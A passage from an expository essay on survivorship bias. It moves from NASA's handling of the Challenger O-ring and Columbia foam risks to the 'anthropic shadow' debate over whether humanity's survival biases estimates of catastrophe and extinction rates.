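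The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident. In an appendix to its report, he objected that NASA had treated earlier safe flights as a reason to accept the same risk again. He compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. NASA had also claimed a safety factor of three because the O-rings had eroded only a third of the way to the point of failure. Feynman replied that a bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

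A player who survives Russian roulette learns nothing about the odds, because they are already known. For the space shuttle, Feynman found estimates of the chance of losing one on a flight that ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. The 24 safe flights before Challenger was lost were some evidence about who was right, but they were only about 1.3 times as likely under management's figure as under the engineers'. The loss of Challenger was 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' figure. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

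The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold could stop the O-rings from sealing. The Rogers Commission later showed how an incomplete comparison had hidden the evidence. The flights with O-ring damage had taken place at joint temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. Adding the flights without damage makes the pattern clear:

| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
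|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be only 0.3%. The air temperature at Challenger's launch was 36°F. Survivorship bias usually comes from leaving out failures, but in this case the flights without damage were left out.

### The foam

Foam insulation often broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in 2003 that this had happened on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable images. One source of large pieces was a foam ramp near the struts that held the shuttle's nose to the tank. The ramp had lost foam on six known flights before January 2003, and all six landed safely. That month, a piece of the ramp struck Columbia's left wing during launch. The shuttle broke apart on its return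 to Earth, killing its crew of seven.

Those six landings gave NASA very little evidence that foam loss was harmless, because under the two-part model they only put an upper bound of 39% on c. The ramp had lost foam on nearly 10% of the flights on which cameras could see it, so the record was compatible with a risk of almost 4% per flight from this ramp alone.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already named this kind of process the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that the people responsible for the boosters had mostly followed the rules rather than knowingly broken them. Each time they found unexpected damage, they analyzed it, judged it acceptable and treated it as normal from then on. They gradually came to accept damage that they would probably have rejected at the start. The Columbia board found the same pattern in NASA's treatment of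 the foam.

Hindsight makes both cases look simpler than they were. Investigators knew which flaw had destroyed each shuttle and could search the records for earlier signs of it. Engineers had also found many other anomalies, most of which never led to a disaster and are now forgotten. To judge NASA fairly, we have to ask whether the O-rings and the foam stood out from these at the time. The case against NASA is stronger for the O-rings, because the agency had formally recognized the problem and engineers objected before the launch.

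NASA had few numbers for ranking its problems. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) explain that pessimistic risk estimates discouraged the agency from using quantitative risk analysis during the Apollo program, and that the few such studies of the shuttle before Challenger had small budgets. The estimates were pessimistic partly because analysts had used cautious values for failure rates instead of averages. NASA later developed accident precursor analysis, which connects the anomalies that engineers find with risk models. These models often rely on historical or generic failure statistics. Maggio, Groen and colleagues applied the method to the shuttle in *Development of NASA's Accident Precursor Analysis Process*.

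At least one analysis identified a relevant danger in advance. Paté-Cornell recalls in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* that NASA's head of mission safety and some of the astronauts were worried about the tiles that protected the shuttle from heat. She and a graduate student, Paul Fischbeck, analyzed the risk using the first 33 flights and published their first results in 1990, before NASA had lost a shuttle to heat-shield damage. Columbia was lost in 2003 after foam made a hole in its heat shield, although the foam hit a carbon panel on the edge of the wing rather than a tile.

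## The anthropic shadow: the argument that survivors underestimate catastrophe

People on the ground survived to count the losses of Challenger and Columbia, but a catastrophe that wiped out humanity, or the animals it evolved from, would have left nobody to count it. Anyone who studies their own planet's past will therefore find no such catastrophes, however common they are in the universe. The term "anthropic shadow" refers both to the past catastrophes that nobody could observe for this reason and to the bias that their absence may cause.

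*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this bias leads people to underestimate the risk of natural catastrophes. The argument faces strong objections, and *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) rejects it outright. Its proponents make the following case.

### The argument step by step

1. Scientists often estimate the risk of a natural catastrophe from how often it has happened, for example by dating craters or layers of volcanic ash.
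2. Observers can exist today only if no past catastrophe killed off their ancestors or left too little time for observers to evolve afterwards.
3. The more catastrophes a planet has, the less likely it is to have observers today. Planets with observers have therefore had fewer catastrophes than average.
4. Earth is a planet with observers, so its past probably contains too few catastrophes, and forecasts that rely on it will be too low.

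This filter doesn't apply to the future. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, points out that we can expect a large catastrophe tomorrow but can't expect to find traces of one from yesterday, because it would have kept us from being here to look.

The better-known doomsday argument estimates how many humans will ever live from a person's place in the order of human births, as Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) explain in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. Unlike the anthropic shadow argument, it doesn't use the record of past catastrophes.

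### Where the factor of 5.5 comes from

The simplest model has one possible catastrophe in one period. P is the chance that it happens, and Q is the chance that humanity survives if it does. Ćirković and colleagues use the example of a volcanic eruption like Toba's, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. They suppose that such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one.

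Of 1,000 planets like this, about 500 have no eruption and keep their observers. The other 500 have an eruption, and observers survive on 50 of them. Only 50 of the 550 planets with observers, or 1 in 11, therefore have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption is 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high.

In general, the share of surviving planets with a catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

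Dividing P by this share gives what Ćirković and colleagues call the overconfidence parameter:

(1 − P + PQ) / Q

| Chance of surviving the catastrophe (Q) | Overconfidence if P is 50% | Overconfidence if P is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.99 |
| 10% | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 50.5 | 99 |

The effect is negligible for catastrophes that people usually survive and grows very large as survival becomes unlikely. It is also larger for rare catastrophes, where the factor is close to 1/Q.

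A single planet's record for one period contains either one eruption or none, so the 1 in 11 is an average over many survivors. Longer records have the same bias. Planets that survive 11 such periods have had one eruption on average, although 11 periods would normally bring 5.5. Only about 1 planet in 700 survives that long.

Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the actual probability is 5.5 times what the survivors would estimate. The critics accept the arithmetic but deny that survivors should correct their estimates this way.

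A second model in the same paper has N periods. Each has a chance α of a disaster, and each disaster has a chance β of killing everyone. The chance that observers exist at the end and find k disasters in their past is

C(N, k) × αᵏ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ × (1 − β)ᵏ

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k periods had the disasters. The last term makes past disasters evidence about how deadly they are, much as near misses at a chemical plant are evidence about its defenses. Surviving two disasters is 81 times as likely if each has a 10% chance of killing everyone as it is if each has a 90% chance. If there were no disasters, the record is no evidence about how deadly one would be.

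### Catastrophes that nobody survives

The overconfidence parameter grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Suppose a catastrophe always kills everyone, and its chance of happening is either 1% or 99%. Out of 1,000 planets, about 990 would still have observers in the first case and about 10 in the second, but in both cases every remaining observer would find a past without this catastrophe. Ćirković and colleagues therefore say that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly cause extinction.

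Their main example is vacuum decay. Physicists have speculated that empty space may not be in its lowest energy state, and that a bubble of a lower state could form and spread at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. Some people worried that particle colliders might trigger this. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees replied that cosmic rays, which have more energy than any collider could reach in the near future, have been hitting the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years without destroying either.

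Ćirković and colleagues agree that natural particle collisions far outnumber those in any collider. But they object to using the survival of the Earth and Moon as evidence that the natural collisions are safe, since nobody could have observed any other outcome. They find the same mistake in a 2008 safety study for the Large Hadron Collider.

Outside information can solve the problem, as it did for Wald's bombers. Earth's history alone can't show that a collision with a black hole is unlikely. Astronomers can estimate that risk from what they know about stars and other objects near the Sun, and this evidence doesn't depend on Earth having survived.

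### Which catastrophes the argument covers

Ćirković and colleagues apply the argument to hazards that could have destroyed our species or its predecessors, that are still quite uncertain, and whose frequency scientists estimate largely from traces on Earth. They list asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, exploding stars and gamma-ray bursts, and extremely strong solar flares.

The bias should be smaller where scientists have other evidence. For exploding stars, they can look at other galaxies. For asteroids, telescope searches now matter more than counting craters. The Moon preserves craters better than Earth does, but dating enough of them isn't yet practical, and most large ones formed during an unusual period about 4 billion years ago. Ćirković and colleagues consider supervolcanoes perhaps the best example of a global catastrophe that originates on Earth.

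They mostly leave out dangers that people create, because ancient history provides little evidence of how often those happen. Collider accidents are an exception, since the same events might occur in nature.

The anthropic shadow should be strongest for recent events. Life had 65 million years to recover from the impact that probably killed the dinosaurs, but if the same impact had happened 2 million years ago, humans would probably not be here. A chart of known craters by age and size shows no large, recent ones, which Ćirković and colleagues offer as a possible illustration of the effect. This is weak evidence, though, because very large impacts are so rare that the last few million years would probably contain none even if impacts were harmless.

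Selection could also make Earth's past look unusually violent. Ćirković notes that mass extinctions can open the way for new kinds of animals, as the loss of the dinosaurs may have done for mammals. If observers evolve only on planets where this happens often enough, they will all find many catastrophes in their planet's past, even if the average planet has had fewer.

### Using the date when Earth formed

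In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) tried to put an upper limit on the rate of cosmic catastrophes without using Earth's survival as evidence. For most of the disasters they considered, they could use the survival of other objects in space instead. Some physicists had worried that a collider could create a tiny black hole, or a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. If nature often destroyed planets in these ways, some of the Sun's other planets would probably be gone, and astronomers wouldn't see so many stars more than 10 billion years old.

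This check doesn't work for vacuum decay. The bubble travels at the speed of light, so nobody can see it destroy another planet before it arrives. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date when Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

If vacuum decay is common, regions of space rarely last long, and most observers should live on planets that formed early. Let τ be the average time before vacuum decay destroys a region. The chance that the region survives for a time t is then e^(−t/τ). Compare Earth with a planet that formed 5 billion years after the Big Bang. Earth's region had to survive for 4.1 billion years longer before its planet even formed:

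| Average time before destruction (τ) | Chance of surviving the extra 4.1 billion years |
|---|---|
| 10 billion years | 66% |
| 2.5 billion years | 19% |
| 1 billion years | 1.7% |

Tegmark and Bostrom did this calculation for every possible formation date. They took the rate at which habitable planets form from an earlier study, which had simulated the build-up of heavy elements and allowed for exploding stars and gamma-ray bursts. They then calculated the chance that an observer's planet would have formed as late as Earth or later. That chance is less than 5% if τ is below 2.5 billion years, less than 1% if τ is below 1.6 billion, and less than 0.1% if τ is below 1.1 billion. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years.

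The method doesn't require knowing how long observers take to evolve, but it assumes that they take about as long on late planets as on early ones. That time then reduces the chance of survival by the same factor for both, so the factor cancels out.

Avoiding the shadow weakens the bound. Thomas calculates that if the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang counted as a record without catastrophe, the 95% lower limit on τ would be 4.5 billion years instead of 2.5 billion.

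Earth's formation date is evidence only about catastrophes that could have stopped the planet from forming. Kent (2005) made this point about the first version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. If a danger begins only when a planet forms, as with asteroid impacts, early and late planets are equally likely to survive to any given age, so Earth's late formation is no evidence about the risk. Vacuum decay is different because it would ruin a region permanently, whether or not the region had any planets. Kent withdrew the comment two days after submitting it. In the extended version of their paper, dated the same day, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the formation date only for vacuum decay.

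Tegmark and Bostrom also derived a limit on the risk from colliders. An earlier safety report had suggested that natural processes would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as a collider would. If natural processes do so at most once in a billion years, that risk is at most 1 in a trillion per year. Kent replied that under more cautious assumptions the report supported a factor of only 10, which would raise the limit to 1 in 10 billion per year.

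Tegmark and Bostrom assume a constant rate of catastrophes and rely on a particular model of planet formation. They expect that a more detailed calculation could change their numbers somewhat, but not their conclusion that the rate is tiny. Their bound doesn't cover catastrophes that a planet can recover from, or those that become possible only with new technology.

### Using the age of humanity

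Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, first used the direct approach, then tested whether the anthropic shadow would change their answer. They considered all natural causes of extinction together, including unknown ones.

Their data are the ages of fossils. Anatomically modern human bones from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, which they round to 200,000. Fossils found more recently in Morocco are about 315,000 years old. The genus *Homo*, which includes earlier species such as *Homo erectus*, goes back about 2 million years.

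If the chance of extinction is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving for t years is about e^(−μt). At a risk of 1 in 87,000 per year, humanity would have had a 10% chance of lasting 200,000 years. At 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been only about one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use these two levels as a modest bound and a nearly certain one:

| Record | Length in years | Annual risk that gives a 10% chance of surviving | Annual risk that gives about a one in a million chance |
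|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, from the Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, from the Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

This is nearly the rule of three with different levels of confidence. For 200,000 years without extinction, that rule gives an upper bound of about 1 in 67,000 on the annual probability of extinction.

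### If observers take a long time to evolve

Early humans could not date fossils or calculate extinction rates. If a species needs a long time to develop that ability, every species that has it will find a long record of its own survival, even if most species die out quickly. To test how much this could weaken their bounds, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recalculated the chance of a 200,000-year record among only those species that last long enough to develop the ability.

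In their first model, a species becomes an observer species through a single step, such as the origin of language, which is equally likely to happen in any year. If the step usually happens quickly, the bounds hardly change. The worst case is a step so unlikely that it almost never happens. The chance that an observer species lasts at least t years is then

(1 + μt) × e^(−μt)

Even so, the modest bound weakens only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000, and the nearly certain bound from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

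The effect is small because a species that dies out quickly can produce observers only if it does so early. Suppose a species typically lasts 1,000 years, but the step needed to produce observers takes a million years on average. The few species that take the step before dying out will do so after about 1,000 years on average, so their scientists would find a short record. A record of 200,000 years is therefore still strong evidence against such a high risk.

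In the second model, the step becomes more likely as time passes, as it might in a growing population. The third model requires several steps in a row. With two steps and the same high risk of extinction, a typical observer would find a record of only about 2,000 years.

In the fourth model, observers always take the same fixed time to evolve. If that time is 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years of the record count as evidence, and the modest bound weakens to about 1 in 2,200. If it is the full 200,000 years, the record provides no bound. The second and third models come close to this result if they make early observers unlikely enough.

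Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider it implausible that observers take a fixed time to evolve. If the annual extinction risk were 1 in 10,000, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about 1 in 500 million (they put it at 1 in 200 million). Anyone who explains our survival by luck that extreme should also consider whether observers could evolve unusually fast, which the fixed-time model rules out. For luck to be the more likely explanation, the chance of observers evolving within 10,000 years would have to be extraordinarily small, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think nobody can dismiss such fast evolution with that much confidence.

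They also cite archaeological evidence that the timing varies. Symbolic art and other signs of modern behavior became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but some people in Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago. This supports their view that development could have gone faster, though art and stone tools are a very different kind of evidence from fossil dates.

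### Checking the bounds against other species

The fate of species that were not our ancestors has little effect on whether we exist, so their extinction rates should be mostly free of the anthropic shadow. In the fossil estimates that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collect, the highest typical rate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million years of a species' existence, or about 1 in 560,000 per year. The typical species in the human family lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. These figures fit the bounds from modern humans. But 1 in 560,000 is higher than the modest bound for *Homo*, the tightest in the table, so that bound has less support from this check.

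Mass extinctions are far rarer still. Even a generous count gives 18 in the last 541 million years, or one every 30 million years.

Large volcanic eruptions are more common. One recent estimate is that an eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometers happens about every 17,000 years. If that is right, and if humanity's annual risk of extinction is below 1 in 87,000, at most about one in five of these eruptions could cause it.

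The evidence from Toba also suggests that people can survive very large eruptions. Some researchers think the eruption nearly wiped out humanity, but this is controversial. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite archaeological evidence that people in South Africa thrived both before and after it, and genetic evidence that the populations of most other great apes did not crash at the time. So the 10% survival chance in the example by Ćirković and colleagues is probably far too low for an eruption of that size. With a 90% survival chance, the factor of 5.5 would shrink to 1.06.

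None of these bounds applies to dangers that our ancestors didn't face, such as nuclear war or engineered diseases. They can still help test claims about natural dangers that modern life has made worse. For example, the claim that a natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year implies that modern conditions such as air travel have raised the risk at least 14-fold, even by the weakest of the direct bounds.

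## Objections to the anthropic shadow, and the replies

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues adjusted their bounds because they worried that humanity's survival might be unreliable evidence. Thomas argues that they had nothing to adjust for, and that people can estimate the risk of a catastrophe from its past frequency in the ordinary way, even if the catastrophe would have kept them from existing.

Thomas accepts that surviving planets have had unusually few catastrophes. But long survival is also evidence that deadly catastrophes are rare, and this cancels the bias in the record.

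### Two effects that cancel

Take the supervolcano example again, in which life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. A geologist on a surviving planet finds one eruption in the last 11 periods. She wants to know whether the chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 per period or 1 in 11. Imagine a million planets of each type:

| | Violent planets (1 in 2) | Quiet planets (1 in 11) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
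| Still have life after 11 periods | 1,393 | 391,000 |
| Still have life and had exactly one eruption | 537 | 38,600 |

Together, the planet's survival and the geologist's record favor the quiet rate by 72 to 1. Among surviving planets, 39% of the violent ones had exactly one eruption, compared with 10% of the quiet ones, so a comparison of survivors alone favors the violent rate by about 4 to 1. But a quiet planet was about 280 times as likely to survive.

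She would get the same 72 to 1 if eruptions were harmless. Violent and quiet planets with exactly one eruption have the same 10% chance of surviving it, so the deaths shrink both groups by the same factor and leave the ratio unchanged.

The factor of 5.5 compares a known chance of eruption with the rate a survivor should expect to find in the record. If the geologist already knew that the chance was 1 in 2, she should expect a survivor's record to have eruptions in only 1 period out of 11. It doesn't follow that finding 1 in 11 should make her believe the chance is 1 in 2. Stambaugh's investor was in the same position. The average return among survivors was too high, but a survivor that showed 5% needed no correction.

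For any observed frequency f and survival chance q, Thomas gives the rate at which f would be the typical record among survivors:

f / (q + (1 − q) × f)

If f is 1/11 and q is 1/10, this is 1/2. People reach this estimate if they treat their survival as given and learn nothing from it.

Thomas calls this mistake base-rate neglect, which means weighing evidence without considering how likely the hypothesis already was. If the geologist started with even odds, her planet's survival should make her 99.6% confident of the quiet rate before she looks at any rocks. Finding one eruption lowers that to 98.6%.

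### The coin, the dog and the Martian

Many people accept this arithmetic but still feel that a catastrophe nobody could have observed must be different. Thomas answers them with a series of cases that starts with an ordinary coin and changes one thing at a time.

Jacob flips a coin many times and estimates its chance of landing heads from the share of heads he sees. This method is uncontroversial. Suppose his dog, Gemma, has a known chance of barking each time she sees heads, say 90%, and she never barks. If there were k heads, the chance of her staying silent is 0.1ᵏ, however biased the coin is. So once Jacob has counted the heads, her silence gives him no further evidence about the coin.

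Jill lives on Mars, where there is no danger of extinction, and studies eruptions on Earth. For her, an eruption corresponds to heads and a fatal eruption to a bark. Because she would have been alive to see Earth destroyed, her evidence has no anthropic shadow, and she should reason as Jacob does.

Jack lives on Earth and couldn't have found a fatal eruption in its past. But he and Jill can know the same history, including that both of them exist. They differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Given everything else they know, each was equally likely to be Jack or Jill, whatever the eruption rate, so Jack should agree with Jill.

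Crisford had made a similar argument in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), about a planet where catastrophes kill nobody but can permanently turn the sky from blue to green. Planets that still have a blue sky have had fewer catastrophes than average, but people on such a planet can ignore the color of the sky once they have counted the catastrophes.

Thomas applies the same reasoning to catastrophes that nobody survives, for which Ćirković and colleagues said the past could give no confidence at all. Jack's record of such catastrophes is always empty. But a coin that lands tails 1,000 times in a row also leaves no record of heads, and people rightly conclude that heads is very unlikely. By the rule of three, the chance of heads is probably below 0.3%.

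### Centenarians found late and cohorts chosen young

Thomas also explains why the standard examples of survivorship bias are misleading here. In one such example, David looks for ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is no evidence that the diet is healthy, because he could have found ten such centenarians even if the diet were quite bad for them.

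Now suppose David chose ten people on the diet at random when they were young, and all ten reached 100. This would be excellent evidence that the diet is healthy. If people have a 20% chance of reaching 100 on a healthy diet and a 10% chance on an unhealthy one, this result is about 1,000 times as likely if the diet is healthy.

In both cases David ends up with people who can't already have died of a heart attack, so he couldn't have seen a failure among them. What he can learn also depends on whether he would have ended up with ten centenarians anyway.

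Thomas makes the same point about a woman who fishes with a net full of six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. Normally her catch is no evidence about smaller fish. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish.

Thomas says that neither of David's cases is exactly like Jack's, which is why the comparison with Jill matters. Jill's case is close to the one in which David chose his cohort young, because Earth was her neighbor from the start and she didn't select it for having survived.

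### What this does to the earlier bounds

Thomas finds base-rate neglect in the other models too. In their correction, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume that humans became observers, although a species with a high extinction risk would probably have died out before producing any.

What we actually know is that humans have survived for 200,000 years and became observers within that time. At an extinction rate of μ per year, the probability of this is

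(chance of becoming observers by year 200,000, given survival) × e^(−200,000μ)

The part in brackets doesn't depend on μ, so it can't favor one extinction rate over another. The uncorrected bounds therefore remain valid even if observers always take 200,000 years to evolve.

Tegmark and Bostrom also assumed that observers evolved, so their limit on vacuum decay is weaker than the one Thomas calculates.

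The practical stakes for natural extinction are fairly small, since both papers found low risks even after allowing for the shadow.

### The Cold War under two rules

Jack's case is difficult because eruptions affect how many people exist. Philosophers have two main rules for such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were randomly drawn from the observers in their world. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), a person's existence also favors hypotheses on which more observers exist. The rules often give conflicting answers, but neither produces an anthropic shadow in a simple example about the Cold War.

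Suppose that only one world exists, and it is equally likely to be high-risk, with a 1% chance of surviving a Cold War, or low-risk, with a 90% chance. A billion people live before the war. If the world survives, another billion live after it. Someone who accepts the anthropic shadow would say that people born after the war can't learn anything from the world's survival, because they wouldn't exist if it hadn't survived.

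Out of 100 possible worlds of each type, 1 high-risk world and 90 low-risk worlds survive. Under SSA, we draw a world and then a person from it. Half of the people in any surviving world live after the war, so the odds for someone who lives then are 90 × ½ to 1 × ½ in favor of low risk. Under SIA, we count people, and 90 billion live after the war in the low-risk worlds compared with 1 billion in the high-risk one. Both rules give odds of 90 to 1, so the chance that the world is high-risk is 1.1%.

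If someone doesn't know when she lives, her probability of being in a high-risk world is 50% under SSA but 35% under SIA, because high-risk worlds have fewer people on average. Once she learns that the war is over, the two rules give the same probability, because every surviving world has the same population.

SSA and SIA can still disagree if the surviving worlds differ in population. In an online discussion of Thomas's paper, Trammell described a world that lasts at most three years, with one observer each year. The chance of extinction at the end of each year is either 50% or 10%, and the two are equally likely. For the observer in the second year, the probability that the risk is 50% falls to 40% under SSA and to 36% under SIA. The SSA figure is higher because, by the doomsday argument, being in the second year is slight evidence that there won't be a third. Under both rules, though,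 surviving the first year is evidence that the risk is lower.

### Bets on survival

The idea that survivors learn nothing from surviving also leads to bad decisions. Crisford imagines a game of Russian roulette with two guns, one of which fires 999 times out of 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If her survival were no evidence of which gun she holds, she shouldn't care whether she keeps it for the next round or switches to the other. But a player who always keeps the gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while a player who always switches has about a 1 in 1,000 chance.

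Planning ahead leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be harmless or to have a 50% chance of killing its user each round. Before using it, a woman writes down the forecasts she will make after each round if she is still alive. Her family will receive money based on the accuracy of those forecasts, whether or not she lives.

She is certain to survive seven rounds with a harmless machine, but has only a 1 in 128 chance with a deadly one. If she does survive them, her best forecast of dying in the next round is therefore 1 in 258. If she ignored her survival, she would say 1 in 4, and her family could expect less money. If planning to say 1 in 258 in this case is best before the game, she has no reason to change her forecast after the seventh round.

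Will Howard challenged this kind of reasoning in the discussion of Thomas's paper, but withdrew the objection after simulating the game it was based on. In the game, a player draws balls from a jar and loses on the first red one. Players who last long enough can choose between another draw and a fixed 10% risk of losing. Howard's objection was that these players have all seen no red balls, so they will think red is rare and draw again, even if the jar is dangerous. Ordinary updating was still the best strategy in the simulation, because few players with dangerous jars get far enough to make the wrong choice.

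### Many planets with the same risk

The anthropic shadow is more plausible if there are many inhabited planets. If enough planets share the same risk, some will have survivors whether that risk is high or low, just as the salesman could always find a surviving mine when enough companies had started. The existence of survivors may therefore seem to be no evidence about the risk.

The table takes a simple case in which each planet has one observer per year and lasts at most two years. The chance of extinction after the first year is either 50% or 10%, and it is the same on every planet. An observer who began with even odds finds herself in the second year. These are the chances she should give to the 50% risk:

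| Rule | One planet | Two planets | Very many planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| SSA, drawing from everyone | 36% | 39% | 41% |
| SSA, drawing only from second-year observers | 36% | 43% | 50% |

Under SSA, an observer reasons as if she were drawn at random from a group called the reference class. If the class includes everyone, she still learns quite a lot from her survival. She learns nothing only if there are very many planets and she leaves all first-year observers out of the class. With such a narrow class, the anthropic shadow is at full strength. The geologist would also lose the 280 to 1 evidence from her planet's survival, and her one eruption would favor the violent rate by 4 to 1.

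Lukas Finnveden raised the two-planet case in the discussion of Thomas's paper. Trammell replied that the difference between 36% and 39% is another effect of the doomsday argument, and Finnveden agreed. They also agreed that a narrow class would probably produce a real shadow, but Trammell thought that nobody had argued for such a class.

Turchin and two anonymous coauthors had defended a similar view in *A Pin and a Balloon* (2022). They count only "qualified observers", people able to understand the anthropic shadow, because they think someone considering a question should reason as a random member of the group considering it. They say such observers have existed for only about 50 years.

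Crisford objects that the reference class the argument needs is arbitrary. It has to contain only observers, including any aliens, at the same stage of history as us, but that stage could mean the time since a planet formed, since life began or since language appeared. In the book *Anthropic Bias*, Nick Bostrom, who helped propose the anthropic shadow, argued that a conclusion is scientifically respectable only if it doesn't depend too much on the choice of reference class. Bostrom used this test to reject the doomsday argument, and Crisford thinks the anthropic shadow fails it too.

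Recent work gives little support for using the narrow class. Brewer and colleagues multiply the chance that a particular person exists by the chance of drawing her from everyone who exists. They argue that the choice of reference class makes no real difference as long as the class is large enough for the question. Their method, applied to the table, gives 41% for very many planets if the class includes everyone. A class of only survivors seems too small for a question about how many planets survive.

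In the discussion of Thomas's paper, the blogger Scott Alexander was more sympathetic to the shadow and suggested that any theory in this field may require strange assumptions about reference classes. That is a fair reason to take the shadow seriously as a possibility, but not to prefer the one reference class that produces it.

As with funds and mines, even the narrow class produces a shadow only to the extent that planets share their risk. If each planet had its own risk, equally likely to be 50% or 10%, all three rules would give 36% when there are very many planets. Planets would fully share the risk of vacuum decay, which depends on the laws of physics, but would probably share much less of the risk from supervolcanoes, since their geology differs.

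### Turchin's other replies

Turchin and coauthors concede SIA is a strong argument against extreme claims, such as vacuum decay every 10,000 years. But they give three reasons for thinking that a milder shadow remains, perhaps one that shortens the expected future of life on Earth by a factor of ten.

One reply is that some dangers may be unavoidable on any planet with observers. Comets may have brought Earth its water, for example, and an impact probably cleared the way for mammals. If every inhabited planet faces impacts, we can't conclude that we live on one without them. This is a good reason to think the risk isn't zero, but it doesn't show that the risk is higher than the record of impacts suggests.

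Defenders of the anthropic shadow also point out that risky planets that survived by luck may outnumber safe ones. Suppose 10,000 planets each have a 1% chance of survival and another 10 are certain to survive. About 100 of the risky planets will survive, so most surviving planets are risky ones. That is correct, but it follows from ordinary updating. The odds that a planet was risky started at 1,000 to 1, and survival reduced them to 10 to 1. The survivors' pessimism comes from the high starting odds, so the argument depends on whether risky planets really are that common.

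Their remaining reason is that life may be more common in more dangerous places. If life can spread between stars, it will be most common where stars are close together, and impacts may be more frequent there too. This could produce a real bias. Thomas assumes that the eruption rate affects survival only through the eruptions that happen, and if the risk is connected with life in some other way, the two effects need not cancel. But the size and even the direction of the bias would depend on that connection, which nobody has measured.

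Turchin and coauthors worry mainly about what they call anthropic fragility. If Earth has been lucky, a catastrophe may be long overdue, and a small human action could set it off. They suggest that a runaway greenhouse might start after 1.5°C to 4.5°C of warming instead of 15°C to 45°C. They get the lower range by dividing the higher one by ten to allow for the shadow, so without a shadow there is no reason to divide. Their better argument doesn't depend on the shadow. Carbon dioxide is now rising faster than it did in earlier warm periods, so Earth's survival of those periods is weaker evidence that it will survive this one.

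### Matching beliefs to chances

People still disagree about when beliefs should match known chances. Suppose a fair coin toss creates 10 people if it lands heads and 100 if it lands tails, and Jacob is among them either way.

Before Jacob knows which person he is, he might give heads a 50% chance. When he learns that he is Jacob, he should raise this to 91%, because his chance of being Jacob was 1 in 10 if the coin landed heads and 1 in 100 if it landed tails. To end up at 50%, he would have had to start at 9%, so he can't give heads a 50% chance both before and after he learns who he is.

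Thomas thinks people should match their beliefs to the chances after learning who they are. They normally know this when they reason about coins, and it would be odd if they had to work out how each flip might affect the future population. This seems sensible, but philosophers dispute it. Someone who matches beliefs to chances before learning who they are may have to accept a version of the doomsday argument and expect more catastrophes.

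However, Jill would have to accept this kind of pessimism too, because the number of people in the world depends on Earth's eruptions for her as much as for Jack, even though her own existence never did. So even if the pessimism is right, it isn't caused by a gap in what survivors can observe.

### The stranger and the inhabitants

A real bias can affect an outsider who sees a world only because it survived. In *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, Burock (2025) argues that such problems are about sampling in general and that observers are not special. In one example, a forest has either a pack of 5 wolves or a pack of 10, and somebody will show you a wolf in either case. Seeing it is no evidence about the size of the pack. But if both packs live in the forest and you happen to spot a random wolf, it has a two-thirds chance of belonging to the larger one.

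Now imagine 1,000 inhabited worlds, each attacked five times. Every attack has the same chance of destroying a world, either 1% or 50%, and the two values are equally likely. Someone then summons a stranger from elsewhere to a randomly chosen surviving world.

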